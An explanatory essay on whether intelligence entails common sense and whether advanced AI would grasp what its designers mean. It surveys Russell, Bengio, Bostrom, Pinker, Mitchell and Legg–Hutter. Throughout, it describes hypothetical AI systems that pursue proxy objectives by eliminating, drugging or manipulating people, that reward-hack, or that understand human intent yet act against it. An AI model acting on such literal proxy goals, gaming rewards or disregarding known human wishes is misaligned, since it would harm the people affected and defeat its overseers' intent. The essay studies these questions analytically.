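# Whether intelligence includes common sense, and whether advanced AI systems would understand what their designers mean

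## What the dispute is about

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether intelligence includes common sense, and their answers affect how dangerous they expect very capable AI systems to be. One imaginary case illustrates most of the disagreement. Someone tells such a system to stop climate change. The system works out that people cause the emissions and considers removing the people. The person who gave the instruction would be horrified, and would never have thought to rule this out.

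Some people reply that no machine capable of carrying out such a plan could misunderstand the request so badly. Others reply that the machine might understand the request correctly, but that this might not change what it does. Both replies depend on how intelligence is defined. Some definitions use human mental abilities as the standard, and so include common sense. Others consider only how well an agent achieves its goals, whatever they are, or how quickly it learns, so common sense matters only where it helps with these.

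The climate case has several versions, which differ on where the fault lies. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave one on BBC radio in 2019, as Wells reported in *Could asking A.I. the wrong question lead to humanity's downfall?* In Russell's version, a system is told to return carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial concentration and finds that the easiest way is to get rid of all humans. If it isn't allowed to kill anyone, it may persuade people to have fewer children instead, which leads to the same result more slowly. The system does what the objective describes, and nobody has misunderstood anything, so the BBC's *AI could become 'an enemy of the human race' warns expert* attributes the danger to machines that are "too competent" at objectives people have not thought through.

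In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio (2023) gives a different version, in which the system designs a virus that kills much of humanity because its instructions did not make clear enough what counted as harm. A reader might make the first reply above, objecting that Bengio has supposed a system smarter than all humans, including in emotional intelligence, and that such a system would hardly need "harm" defined.

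By September 2026 the scenario had reached the daily press. Avvenire's *IA e clima, l'apocalisse può attendere* (2026) asked two Italian climate scientists about it. Antonello Pasini called it science fiction. Riccardo Valentini said that a company using a model to cut its emissions obviously has to tell the model to keep production and income where they are. That is sensible advice for a company running simulations, but it is much less clear whether anyone could write out all such conditions for a system acting on the whole world.

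### Three questions

The debate often runs together three questions:

1. Would the system know the intent behind the instruction, meaning what the person wanted to happen as opposed to what the words or code literally say?
2. Would it act on that knowledge?
3. Does the word "intelligence" settle either of these?

For the climate case, a system counts as knowing the person's intent if it can state that intent correctly or predict which outcomes the person would object to.

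Whether a system understands what people want is separate from whether it aims to do it. A system that aims to do what people want but understands them poorly might start work on the virus by mistake. It needs better information about people, and an explanation would stop it. A system that understands people very well but aims only at the carbon dioxide level needs a different aim, because it would learn nothing new from an explanation and its understanding of what people want might even help it get around their objections.

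*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) responds to the common reaction that such a smart AI would know what we wanted it to do. It argues that the AI may well know, but will not do what we want unless its optimisation lines up with human values. It uses an example from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who imagined a machine that turns the whole Earth into computing hardware to improve its chances of proving a mathematical conjecture. Such a machine might correctly predict that humans would disapprove.

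Other writers do not keep the questions separate. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) takes up an objection that it attributes to the psychologist Steven Pinker among others: how could an AI be smart enough to count as a superintelligence (an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains) and yet dumb enough to misunderstand our commands? It replies that nothing in principle prevents a highly intelligent AI from having an objective that leads to terrible actions. That may be true, but it is a point about the AI's goals and does not answer the objection, which is about understanding. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) attributes unintended harm to a "lack of proper understanding of context", and then, within a few lines, describes an AI that turns people into paper clips because it does not prioritise human life. A system could have either of these defects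 without the other.

The third question is about the meaning of words, but it affects the answer to the first. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) describes the view that a machine is not "human-level" unless it shares our common sense. Under that definition, the answer to the first question is yes for every human-level system, but we don't yet know which systems will qualify. The survey replies that some intelligent people largely lack common sense, ethics, or goals that fit with everyone else's. People who accept the sceptics' definition can answer that these are marginal cases, or that such people still know perfectly well what a request means.

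Others object to the wording of the second question. Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026), in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, argue that present models lack the intentions characteristic of human agents, so it is misleading to say that a model "disobeys". One can still ask about behaviour, namely whether a system that can state what its designers wanted does that or something else.

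### What common sense consists of

Common sense is everyday knowledge and judgement about objects, people and situations, including what speakers leave unsaid because it is obvious. It has at least three parts, and a system could be strong in one and weak in another.

Knowledge of objects is the easiest kind to illustrate. Lenat (1995) points out that cutting a lump of peanut butter in half leaves two lumps of peanut butter, but when a table is cut in half, neither half is a table. Textbooks and encyclopedias, even those for children, seldom state such facts. Lenat remarks that saying them to another person would probably confuse or insult the listener.

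Knowledge of people includes facts about social life, for example that two colleagues who sat side by side probably know each other. It also includes what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) asked OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe, and the version available that year answered incorrectly. Presumably no document states the answer, but a person infers it at once from knowing that Putin is an adult and that adults know animals breathe.

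The third part is the reading of unstated wishes, and the climate case turns mostly on this. Words alone rarely fix what a speaker means. Lenat and Marcus compare "Every Swede has a king" with "Every Swede has a mother". The grammar is identical, but in logical notation the sentences differ:

- There is one king *x* such that, for every Swede *y*, *x* is *y*'s king.
- For every Swede *y*, there is some mother *x* such that *x* is *y*'s mother.

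Listeners choose the right reading without noticing, because they know about monarchies and families. They interpret requests the same way. In the Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence King Midas Problem*, Russell describes a request as evidence of a person's real wishes, not as "ground truth" about them. A listener with common sense treats "stop climate change" as evidence about a person who also wants food, hospitals and grandchildren. The listener can also ask what the person means. Lenat and Marcus say a trustworthy AI should be able to judge whether a clarifying question would help when a person is vague.

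### Why common sense came to look like a separate problem

In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1959) observed that programs had begun to solve problems that take high intelligence in humans, but nobody had yet programmed verbal reasoning so simple that almost anyone can do it. He proposed a program called the advice taker, which would store its knowledge as sentences in a formal language, draw conclusions from them, and carry out any conclusion that took the form of a command. McCarthy defined a program as having common sense if it works out for itself a "sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" of what it already knows and whatever people tell it.

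This definition concerns inference and includes wishes only as further premises. If an advice taker is given the sentences "emissions must stop" and "without people there would be no emissions", removing people is one candidate plan among others. Only another premise, that the person asking wants people to live, counts against it. McCarthy saw the appeal of relying on such premises. We instruct humans mostly by describing a situation and adding a few commands, and this works because the listener already knows so much. The difficulty was getting that knowledge into a machine.

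Cyc, which Lenat began in 1984, was the largest attempt to write common sense into a computer by hand. Lenat liked to tell how a 1980s program diagnosed his Chevy with measles, and Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* (2023) repeats the story as an example of expertise without common sense. Cyc's staff entered everyday facts as explicit rules from which an inference engine could draw conclusions. According to Lenat's obituary at Dignity Memorial, he estimated in 1986 that even approaching success would take 350 person-years of work, and he and his collaborators eventually put in more than 2,000 and wrote over 25 million rules. Another difficulty was that nearly every rule holds only by default. Lenat and Marcus also point out that a logical language rich enough to express anything one can say in English makes the inference engine far too slow, and Cyc's engineers had to find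 ways around this trade-off. By 2016, when MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described Cyc's commercial launch, hand-written rules already looked old-fashioned beside neural networks. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) reports that Cyc's reception outside Lenat's company stayed lukewarm, possibly because it was a closed system.

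This history made it natural to think of common sense as a separate component that a machine could lack while excelling at everything else. Language models have weakened this view because they learn a great deal of everyday knowledge from text without anyone writing the rules. Researchers now test how much they learn.

### Goals and their stand-ins

Even if the system knows what the person wanted, what it does next depends on its final goal, which is what an agent pursues for its own sake and not as a means to something else. If its final goal is to do what the person wants, it will use that knowledge to choose its plan. If its final goal is a certain concentration of carbon dioxide, the knowledge is useful only for achieving that goal, for example by helping the system predict who will object.

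The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis because intelligence and goals can vary independently, like positions along the two axes of a graph. A superintelligence could, in principle, care about nothing except counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allows small exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

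The thesis depends on Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. This instrumental intelligence does not include assessing the goal itself. Bostrom finds support in David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. On that view, a system could believe that people want to live without wanting them to live. But the thesis does not require Hume to be right, because a strong enough standing desire could override beliefs that motivate by themselves.

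The thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. By itself, it does not establish how likely a real system is to have a harmful goal. Bostrom notes that it also does not imply that designers could easily give a superintelligence whatever goal they chose. The thesis does not address whether a system would *know* what people intend.

A more practical difficulty is that designers cannot write down everything they want. Instead, they write a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in such as a score or a reward. The carbon dioxide level in Russell's example is a proxy that tracks what people want from climate policy fairly well, as long as nobody finds an extreme way to lower it. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reports Russell's view that no objective can include and correctly weigh every goal, exception and caveat,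 and that we do not even know what the right ones are.

Bengio's example of a proxy comes from business. Society wants companies to supply useful goods without doing harm, but finds that hard to enforce, so it tells them to maximise profit within the law. Some then pollute and pay the fine because it costs less than they gain. Everyone involved may understand perfectly well what society intended. AI researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on a proxy objective in a way its designers did not intend. Hattiangadi and colleagues point out that this happens even in machines as primitive as the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, so reward hacking alone is not evidence that a system understood the intent and disregarded it.

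### The singularity paradox

In 2012 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy named the puzzle the "singularity paradox," after the singularity, the point at which machines begin to design ever smarter machines. In *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (2012), he wrote, "Superintelligent machines are feared to be too dumb to possess commonsense."

Yampolskiy's example is an order to "make all people happy". Any human would immediately understand this as a request for things like health, wealth and loving relationships, but a superintelligence might find other ways to satisfy it. It could lobotomise everyone, give them permanent smiles by surgery, or supply a daily cocktail of drugs. It could also kill everyone, since "all people are happy" is trivially true when there are no people. Yampolskiy writes that the machine would consider only which method is fastest or uses the fewest resources.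 He concludes that such a machine "clearly lacks commonsense".

That conclusion is too quick, because a machine that picks the cheapest method may know that people would hate it and be choosing by cost alone. The machine lacks the common sense to understand the request only if it doesn't know this. If it does know, it understands the request but pursues something else, and there is little apparent paradox unless intelligence also requires a machine to care about what it understands.

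Yampolskiy also records the objection that a superintelligent machine perhaps has, by definition, at least as much common sense as an average human, and will act accordingly. The first step of this argument goes from the word "superintelligent" to an ability to understand people, and the second goes from that ability to good behaviour. Someone could accept the first step but reject the second on the basis of the orthogonality thesis, or reject the first because their definition of intelligence doesn't include common sense.

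## Definitions that make common sense part of intelligence

The objection that Yampolskiy records is based on the assumption that a superintelligent machine has common sense by definition. Whether that is true depends on the definition used. The definitions that support the objection all take humans as the model, but they set different requirements for a machine.

### The psychologists' statement

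Other researchers still use a definition of intelligence that the American psychologist Linda Gottfredson wrote in *Mainstream Science on Intelligence*, a statement published in the Wall Street Journal in December 1994. The statement appeared during the public quarrel over *The Bell Curve*, a book about intelligence and social class in the United States. Gottfredson wanted to set out what researchers regarded as settled. She invited 131 of them to sign, of whom 52 agreed, 48 refused and 31 did not answer. Little can be inferred about the definition from the refusals, because the statement contained 25 conclusions, some about differences between groups.

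*Mainstream Science on Intelligence* says that intelligence involves the ability to "reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly, comprehend complex ideas" and to learn quickly and from experience. Gottfredson describes it as "a broader and deeper capability for comprehending our surroundings" than book learning or skill at taking tests. She explains this capability as "catching on", "making sense" of things, or "figuring out" what to do.

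Under this definition, a machine that proves theorems but cannot make sense of a kitchen is not intelligent. It is less clear whether the definition covers understanding requests, since Gottfredson does not mention other people's intentions. But our surroundings include people who ask for things, and a listener who took "stop climate change" as permission to remove the population would have failed to catch on to what the speaker meant.

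The words about figuring out what to do can mean working out how to get what one wants, as a burglar does when he finds a way past an alarm. On that reading, the definition includes common sense and leaves goals open. The words could also mean working out what one *ought* to do, but nothing else in the wording suggests this.

Gottfredson was also describing how people differ. Nearly all adults know that half a table is not a table, so she had no reason to list such knowledge. A machine may lack it, so a definition meant for machines needs more detail.

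### Pinker and Russell

Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* (2018) is more explicit about requests, treating the ability to work out what a speaker intends in context as intelligence itself rather than something engineers would have to add.

In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell* (2020), Pinker applied this idea to accident scenarios. In one scenario, a system assigned to regulate the water level behind a dam floods a town. In another, a system with the goal of curing cancer gives people tumours to experiment on. Pinker called such stories self-refuting, because they require both foolish designers and a foolish system. Even when designing a car, he said, engineers don't only try to make it fast, but also give it brakes, a steering wheel and a catalytic converter. He said that "AI that avoids idiocies like that is just AI", adapting Russell's remark that nobody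 talks about building bridges that don't fall down, because people just call that building bridges.

Russell suggested that they stop using the word "intelligent", since Pinker seemed to use it to mean that a system always behaves as we would wish. "Of course, if you define intelligence that way, then there isn't an issue," he said. The question would then be how to create such a system. Russell said that AI researchers instead know how to build a "superoptimizer", which takes an objective from its designers and pursues it as effectively as it can. Pinker agreed that a superoptimizer with a single goal would be a menace, but he called it "self-evidently unintelligent". By this point they agreed about how the machine would behave, but still disagreed about what to call it and whether anyone would be foolish enough to build it.

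Pinker and Russell also disagreed about whether more goals would help. Russell argued that any list of goals, however long, amounts to a single ranking of possible futures and is still incomplete. Nobody would think to include the colour of the sky, yet many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. An optimiser tends to push anything missing from the list to an extreme if doing so helps achieve the goals on it. Pinker's car has brakes because its designers knew that drivers need to stop, but Russell worries about needs that the designers never thought of.

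Pinker's position is hard to make consistent. Earlier in the conversation he agreed that what a system wants and how well it gets it are logically independent, and he later called the orthogonality thesis a fancy name for Hume's distinction between goals and intelligence. If so, a system that wants only a certain water level makes no mistake about means when it floods the town. To call it stupid, Pinker has to count weighing one goal against others as part of intelligence, and the system can only do that if it has the other goals. His definition guarantees that an intelligent system would know what people want, but it would guarantee good behaviour only if intelligence included having the right goals, which contradicts his remarks about Hume.

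Pinker's doubts about whether intelligence is one thing also count against his reassurance. In February 2023, in the Harvard Gazette's *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?*, he said that no single scale of intelligence covers all conceivable minds, and that we would probably always have devices that exceed humans at some challenges and not at others. As an example of a failure, he described asking ChatGPT whether Mabel was alive at noon if she was alive at 9 a.m. and at 5 p.m. It answered that nobody had specified this. Later models do far better on such questions, but the general point stands. If abilities come separately, a machine could be better than any virologist at designing viruses and still be poor at understanding requests, and its viruses would be just as dangerous if Pinker refused to call it superintelligent.

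### Mitchell's two debates

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has defended a similar view in two debates. The earlier one was with Russell on the Munk Debates podcast, on the motion that the quest for true AI is a great existential risk. Mitchell considered a general-purpose system that is given a simple task and uses up all the energy in the universe to carry it out. She argued that such a system would lack common sense that even humans have, so it would be wrong to credit it with superhuman intelligence. In her view, a truly intelligent machine would understand what we mean when our instructions are incomplete. Russell replied by citing the orthogonality thesis and the difficulty of writing down what we mean by "good" as a single objective.

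One listener who wrote about the debate concluded that Mitchell and Russell meant different things by "intelligence." Russell meant the capacity to influence the future flexibly in pursuit of many different goals, which is close to AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition. Mitchell meant something closer to being responsive and helpful. English allows both uses. People may hesitate to call a corporation intelligent when it pursues one rigid goal with great success, yet readily call a dog intelligent because it responds so closely to its owner, although the dog changes very little in the world.

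This diagnosis explains why the two talked past each other, but it attributes a stronger claim to Mitchell than her example requires. A system could understand an incomplete instruction without being helpful, just as grown children often know what their parents hoped for them and choose something else.

The second event was the 2023 Munk debate on AI risk. In her opening statement, quoted in *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence*, Mitchell called the climate case an example of the "fallacy of dumb superintelligence", a phrase that apparently comes from the AI researcher Richard Loosemore. The fallacy is to suppose that a machine could be smarter than humans in all respects and "still lack any common sense understanding of humans", including of why they asked it to fix the climate.

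Taken literally, this is correct, because understanding humans is one of the ways the machine is supposed to be smarter. But *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* replies that this is only about what the machine knows, not what it wants to do.

*The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* has "partial" in its title because developers might be able to use an AI system's understanding of what they mean. A neural network learns fairly gradually, so they could pause its training once it has a workable concept of, for example, human flourishing but is not yet too capable to correct. They could then direct its goals at that concept instead of defining flourishing by hand. Training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers already works somewhat like this. A limited number of ratings can have a large effect because the model has already learned from text most of the concepts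 the raters have in mind. If this is right, common sense makes it easier to build a system that acts on our intent, but someone still has to build it that way. The paper also leaves open whether the goals would stay the same as the system continued to learn.

Mitchell made a different kind of argument in *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, a December 2022 essay in Quanta Magazine. She doubts that a machine could surpass humans in every cognitive task and still be mechanical, with goals that people have to insert. She writes that nothing in current psychology or neuroscience supports the idea that intelligence could work this way. In humans, at least, intelligence is deeply interconnected with goals, values, a sense of self, and a social and cultural environment. She thinks it much more likely that a generally intelligent system would have to develop its goals through its own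 upbringing, as we do.

This is a factual claim, so its truth does not depend on how one defines intelligence. If true, it would bear on what such a system does as well as what it knows. However, the evidence comes only from humans, who acquire their abilities and values together in childhood. We would expect the two to be closely connected in people even if engineers could separate them in a machine. The claim also offers limited comfort, because if designers could not easily insert goals, they might not get the goals they wanted. A system might develop values that suit its own circumstances better than ours.

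### A definition with a score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to test whether a particular machine meets its definition, which neither Pinker nor Mitchell does. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper's many co-authors include Bengio and Marcus.

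Hendrycks and colleagues turn this into a measurement by adapting the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that underlies almost all the major individually administered intelligence tests. Psychologists derived it using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities and those into narrow ones. Hendrycks and colleagues use ten broad abilities, among them general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, vision and several kinds of memory. Each is worth 10 points, and a system counts as AGI when it scores all 100.

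Common sense is one of five parts of general knowledge and is worth 2 points. It is defined as the "vast set of shared, obvious background knowledge about how the world works". The sample questions include what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete, whether it takes longer to make a sandwich or to bake a loaf, and whether people would typically get angry if they found out that someone had burned children for fun.

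To earn the 2 points, a system must pass two existing tests without using search or other tools, and there is no partial credit. It must score above 85% on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, and above 80% on the part of the ETHICS test that covers common-sense moral judgements.

Other parts of the score also bear on whether a system would grasp what someone wants:

| Ability | Points available | What the system has to do | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
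|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 2 | Answer questions about everyday physical tasks and judge clear moral cases | 2 | 2 |
| Theory of mind | 2 | Work out what a character knows, for example whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a sealed can are mouldy | 0 | 2 |
| Reading single sentences | 1 | Work out what "it" refers to when a trophy won't fit in a suitcase because "it was too large" | No separate score | No separate score |
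| Associative memory | 4 | Among other things, remember a user's preferences and corrections and keep applying them without a reminder | 0 | 0 |
| All ten abilities | 100 | | 27 | 57 |

These were still the latest official scores in August 2026, when the website of Hendrycks and colleagues listed no models after GPT-5. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expected GPT-5.4 to do better, especially on memory, but gave no measured result. He also guessed that even a full score would not be enough for AGI, because some of the missing abilities are hard to benchmark.

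GPT-4 earned full marks for common sense when its total score was only 27. On this measure, common sense came early, but both models lack long-term memory.

The pass marks are not very demanding, however, since a system can get nearly a fifth of the moral cases wrong and still receive full marks. Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat such tests as necessary but not sufficient, and they advise evaluators to reword the questions in case a developer has trained a model on them. The common-sense tests also use only text. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) report that the best models in autumn 2025 did only slightly better than chance at judging whether the events in a video were physically plausible. That ability counts towards the vision score, so a model could get full marks for common sense and still fail to notice when a video shows something impossible.

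The common-sense tests carry so little weight that a system could fail them, pass everything else, and score 98. It would not be AGI, since that takes 100, but people tend to quote the total. Khoja and Hiscott's forecast, for example, is about when a public model will first score above 95, which a model with no common sense at all could do. Khoja thinks there is an even chance of a public model passing 95 by the end of 2028.

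Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a total score can hide a critical failure, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that strengths should not make up for weaknesses. When it recalculates the results on this stricter basis, both GPT-4 and GPT-5 look far less general. But the calculation starts from the scores for the ten broad abilities, and a model without common sense would lose only 2 of the 10 points for one of them, so even the stricter method might barely lower its overall score.

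None of the tests in the table measures whether a system acts well towards people. The question about burning children concerns how others would react, so a system that did not itself object to burning children could answer it correctly. A perfect score is therefore evidence that a system knows some of what people want, but much weaker evidence about what it would do.

### What follows from a definition

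Suppose everyone agreed to call a machine intelligent only if it had common sense. "Intelligent machines have common sense" would then be true by definition. To conclude that we are safe from misunderstandings, we would also need to show that the powerful machines people build will be intelligent in this sense, which the definition doesn't establish. Anyone who doubted that a powerful machine would have common sense would have the same reason to doubt that it would be intelligent.

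Pinker's example of bridges illustrates the problem. If "bridge" means a structure that stays up, then no bridge has ever collapsed, but inspectors would still have to find out which structures across the river will stay up.

A powerful AI might lack common sense. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. One can engineer and produce a new pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and another can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on power grids and financial systems. Under their definition, neither needs the full range of human abilities, so neither is guaranteed to have common sense.

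In the Future of Life Institute conversation, Russell gave the example of the algorithms that choose posts on social media, which already influence what billions of people read although, as he put it, they don't know that human beings exist. He also recalled that Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Facebook, had told him that one would have to be extremely stupid to give a powerful system the wrong objective and deploy it worldwide. When Russell asked about Facebook's practice of maximising clicks, LeCun said that the company had given this up years earlier because it had been the wrong objective. Facebook's engineers had built a system without common sense, though they presumably had plenty themselves.

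These examples are narrower than the climate case. A system that could reorganise the whole world would have to predict how people would react, and it might well need a good understanding of them to do so. This argument is better than the one from the definition because it is about what the task requires, so it applies whether or not we call the machine intelligent.

People also announce AGI without defining it. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought we had reached it. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition or a test. A listener with a human-based definition in mind would infer that Astra has common sense. The paper discusses Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in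 which a system explores unfamiliar environments and works out the goal without any instructions in words. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. These scores are strong evidence that Astra can cope with novelty, but they provide little evidence about how it interprets a person's wishes, because nobody asks it for anything in this test.

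Some defenders of a demanding definition reject claims that AGI is already here. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that people who make such claims have weakened the term, and that neither high benchmark scores nor correct solutions to open problems in mathematics amount to general intelligence. If they are right about the word, a system can solve problems that had defeated mathematicians and still not be generally intelligent. A more demanding definition excludes more of these powerful systems, and whatever a human-based definition guarantees about intelligent machines does not apply to the systems it excludes.

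The human-based definitions are still useful. They fit the way most people talk, since few would call an assistant intelligent if they had to spell out every obvious condition. They also name abilities that people want in a machine. Mitchell's Quanta Magazine essay begins with the old computer on which she learned to program. It had a command called DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean". When she typed something that produced an error, she could enter DWIM and the computer would guess what she had meant. It was right surprisingly often. In 2020 Pinker complained that a digital assistant, asked for nearby fast-food restaurants other than McDonald's, would list the nearby McDonald's.

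Developers have a commercial reason to give their systems common sense, because customers don't want to pay for an assistant that lacks it. This incentive supports the missing premise better than any definition does. It is strongest for everyday requests, where customers notice a misunderstanding at once and complain. It is weaker for a request like "stop climate change", which hardly any customer will ever be able to try.

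## Definitions that count only reaching goals or learning

A definition based on human abilities is little help for comparing a rat, a chess program and a language model. Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted to put every possible agent on one scale. In *Universal Intelligence*, they collected definitions from psychologists, kept their common features, and concluded: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

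One of the definitions Legg and Hutter collected mentions common sense. Alfred Binet, who developed the first modern intelligence test in 1905, thought that the basis of intelligence was judgement, "otherwise called good sense, practical sense". Legg and Hutter regard Binet's view as similar to theirs, but they leave good sense out of their own definition because they define intelligence as the *effect* of such abilities. They treat Gottfredson's list (reasoning, planning, learning quickly and so on) the same way. Common sense therefore counts only to the extent that it improves results. An agent that lacks one of these abilities will do worse in some environments, so it will score lower even though the definition doesn't name the ability.

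### The formula

Legg and Hutter imagine an agent and an environment that take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible.

They considered telling the agent its goal in words, but decided against it because the agent would have to understand language, and they wanted a measure that also works for dogs and cats. This reason is sensible, but the resulting set-up contains no requests, so an agent has nothing to misunderstand in the way that people worry about in the climate case.

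The intelligence of an agent is then:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and chooses the next action.
- μ is an environment, including the way it hands out rewards. Two environments can contain the same objects and people but reward different things.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter allow only environments in which the total can't exceed 1.
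- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment on some chosen computer, which they call the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of program length halves it.
- Σ means that we add up the results over every environment that a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many.
- Υ is the agent's score.

The weights favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An intelligent person asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers and gives 58 next, but nobody would guess that. Under Legg and Hutter's weights, an agent that expects simple patterns will do better on average than one that doesn't.

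Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K in general, but we can still compare some agents. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, would do very well in one fairly complex environment and badly nearly everywhere else. It therefore ranks below a simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards.

### A high score without understanding anyone

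Common sense can matter very little to the score. Suppose there are only two environments. One is a simple game without people, with K = 5. The other has K = 20 and contains people, and an agent gets no reward there unless it works out what they want. Agent X plays the game perfectly but fails completely with people. Agent Y plays the game slightly worse but understands people perfectly.

| | Reward in the game (weight 2^(−5) = 0.03125) | Reward with people (weight 2^(−20) ≈ 0.00000095) | Score |
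|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 1 | 0 | 0.03125 |
| Agent Y | 0.9 | 1 | about 0.02813 |

X ranks higher, although it understands nobody. The environment with people has only 1/32,768 of the weight of the game, so Y's perfect result there makes almost no difference. Y would need 3,277 environments like the one with people to overtake X. Even the 20-bit figure is generous to Y, because 20 bits is the length of two and a half typed characters, and a program that simulates people would surely be far longer.

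X is a strange agent, however, because something that learns well enough to master a huge variety of environments would normally apply the same methods to people. Legg and Hutter describe the agent with the highest possible score, which they call AIXI. It considers every environment that fits what it has seen so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the greatest expected reward. No real computer could run AIXI, but an agent like it would treat people as one more pattern to learn, because doing well in every environment, including those with people, requires predicting them.

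This is a good reason to expect a very general learner to know what people want. Whether it acts on that knowledge depends on its goal, which here is the reward. Suppose one environment rewards the agent for satisfying the person who asked it to stop climate change, and another rewards it only for a low concentration of carbon dioxide. The best possible agent would work out what the person meant in both environments, but would act on it only in the first.

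Legg and Hutter take a similarly practical view of understanding. They discuss John Searle's "Chinese room", a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. The question is whether anything in the room understands Chinese. Legg and Hutter reply that understanding matters to them only if it affects performance, in which case their score already measures it in part.

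### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on which computer runs it. Mathematicians usually regard this as harmless because one computer can imitate another using a fixed translation program. Switching computers therefore changes K by at most a constant number of bits. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a switch could still change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent machines as long as the computers used to measure K were simple.

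In the toy case, a change of 15 bits reverses the ranking. Suppose the reference machine has a built-in simulation of people, so that the environment with people has K = 5 and the game has K = 20. X now scores about 0.00000095 and Y about 0.03125.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the problem is much worse than this. For any agent that a computer could run, even one that does nothing, there is a reference machine on which the agent scores as close to the maximum as one likes. To favour a given agent, they choose a machine on which one particular environment has a very short program. That environment behaves normally as long as the agent being scored does what the favoured agent would do, but gives no reward ever again after any departure. It gets so much of the weight that copying the favoured agent becomes the best policy. A similar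 choice of machine can make AIXI score close to the minimum. Hutter, who had helped to invent the measure, concludes with Leike that intelligence in this sense is "entirely subjective".

They describe the machines in their proofs as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine that could be used to exclude them. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the measure.

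So the intelligence score the formula gives an agent without common sense depends on how much weight environments with people get, and the choice of reference machine determines that weight. We could choose a machine that gives these environments a lot of weight because we care about people, but then we would have brought back a human standard.

Counting all problems equally also has odd results. In *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2021) argues that AI is already smarter than any human if we average performance across all possible problems, because one person can learn only a tiny share of them. He meant the machines of 2020, combined into a single agent that could translate hundreds of languages and win most games. Years later, ChatGPT still failed to tell Pinker whether Mabel was alive at noon. Yampolskiy reserves the term AGI for an agent that can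 learn anything that any other agent can learn. No human meets this standard. A machine that did would at least be able to learn what people mean, since people can.

### Loosemore's objection

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, complains that Legg and Hutter try to "legislate away" the ordinary meaning of intelligence. He accepts that scientists often replace an everyday definition with a more rigorous one, but only if the new definition makes the old one clearer, and he thinks this one does not. He would start from what the world's seven billion existing intelligences already do. He also suspects that the motive is to defend the scenario in which a machine puts everyone on a dopamine drip to make them happy. When critics say such a machine would not be intelligent, defenders can answer that it is intelligent under the rigorous definition.

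Loosemore is right that the definition is far from ordinary usage. Few people would call X more intelligent than Y. The appeal to rigour is also weaker than it looked in 2007, because the score depends so heavily on the reference machine that it is a poor reason to overrule the word's ordinary meaning.

But he goes too far in saying that the definition clarifies nothing. It explains why most people hesitated to call Deep Blue intelligent even though it played brilliant chess. It also lets us ask how capable something is before asking what it wants, which is difficult with the everyday word.

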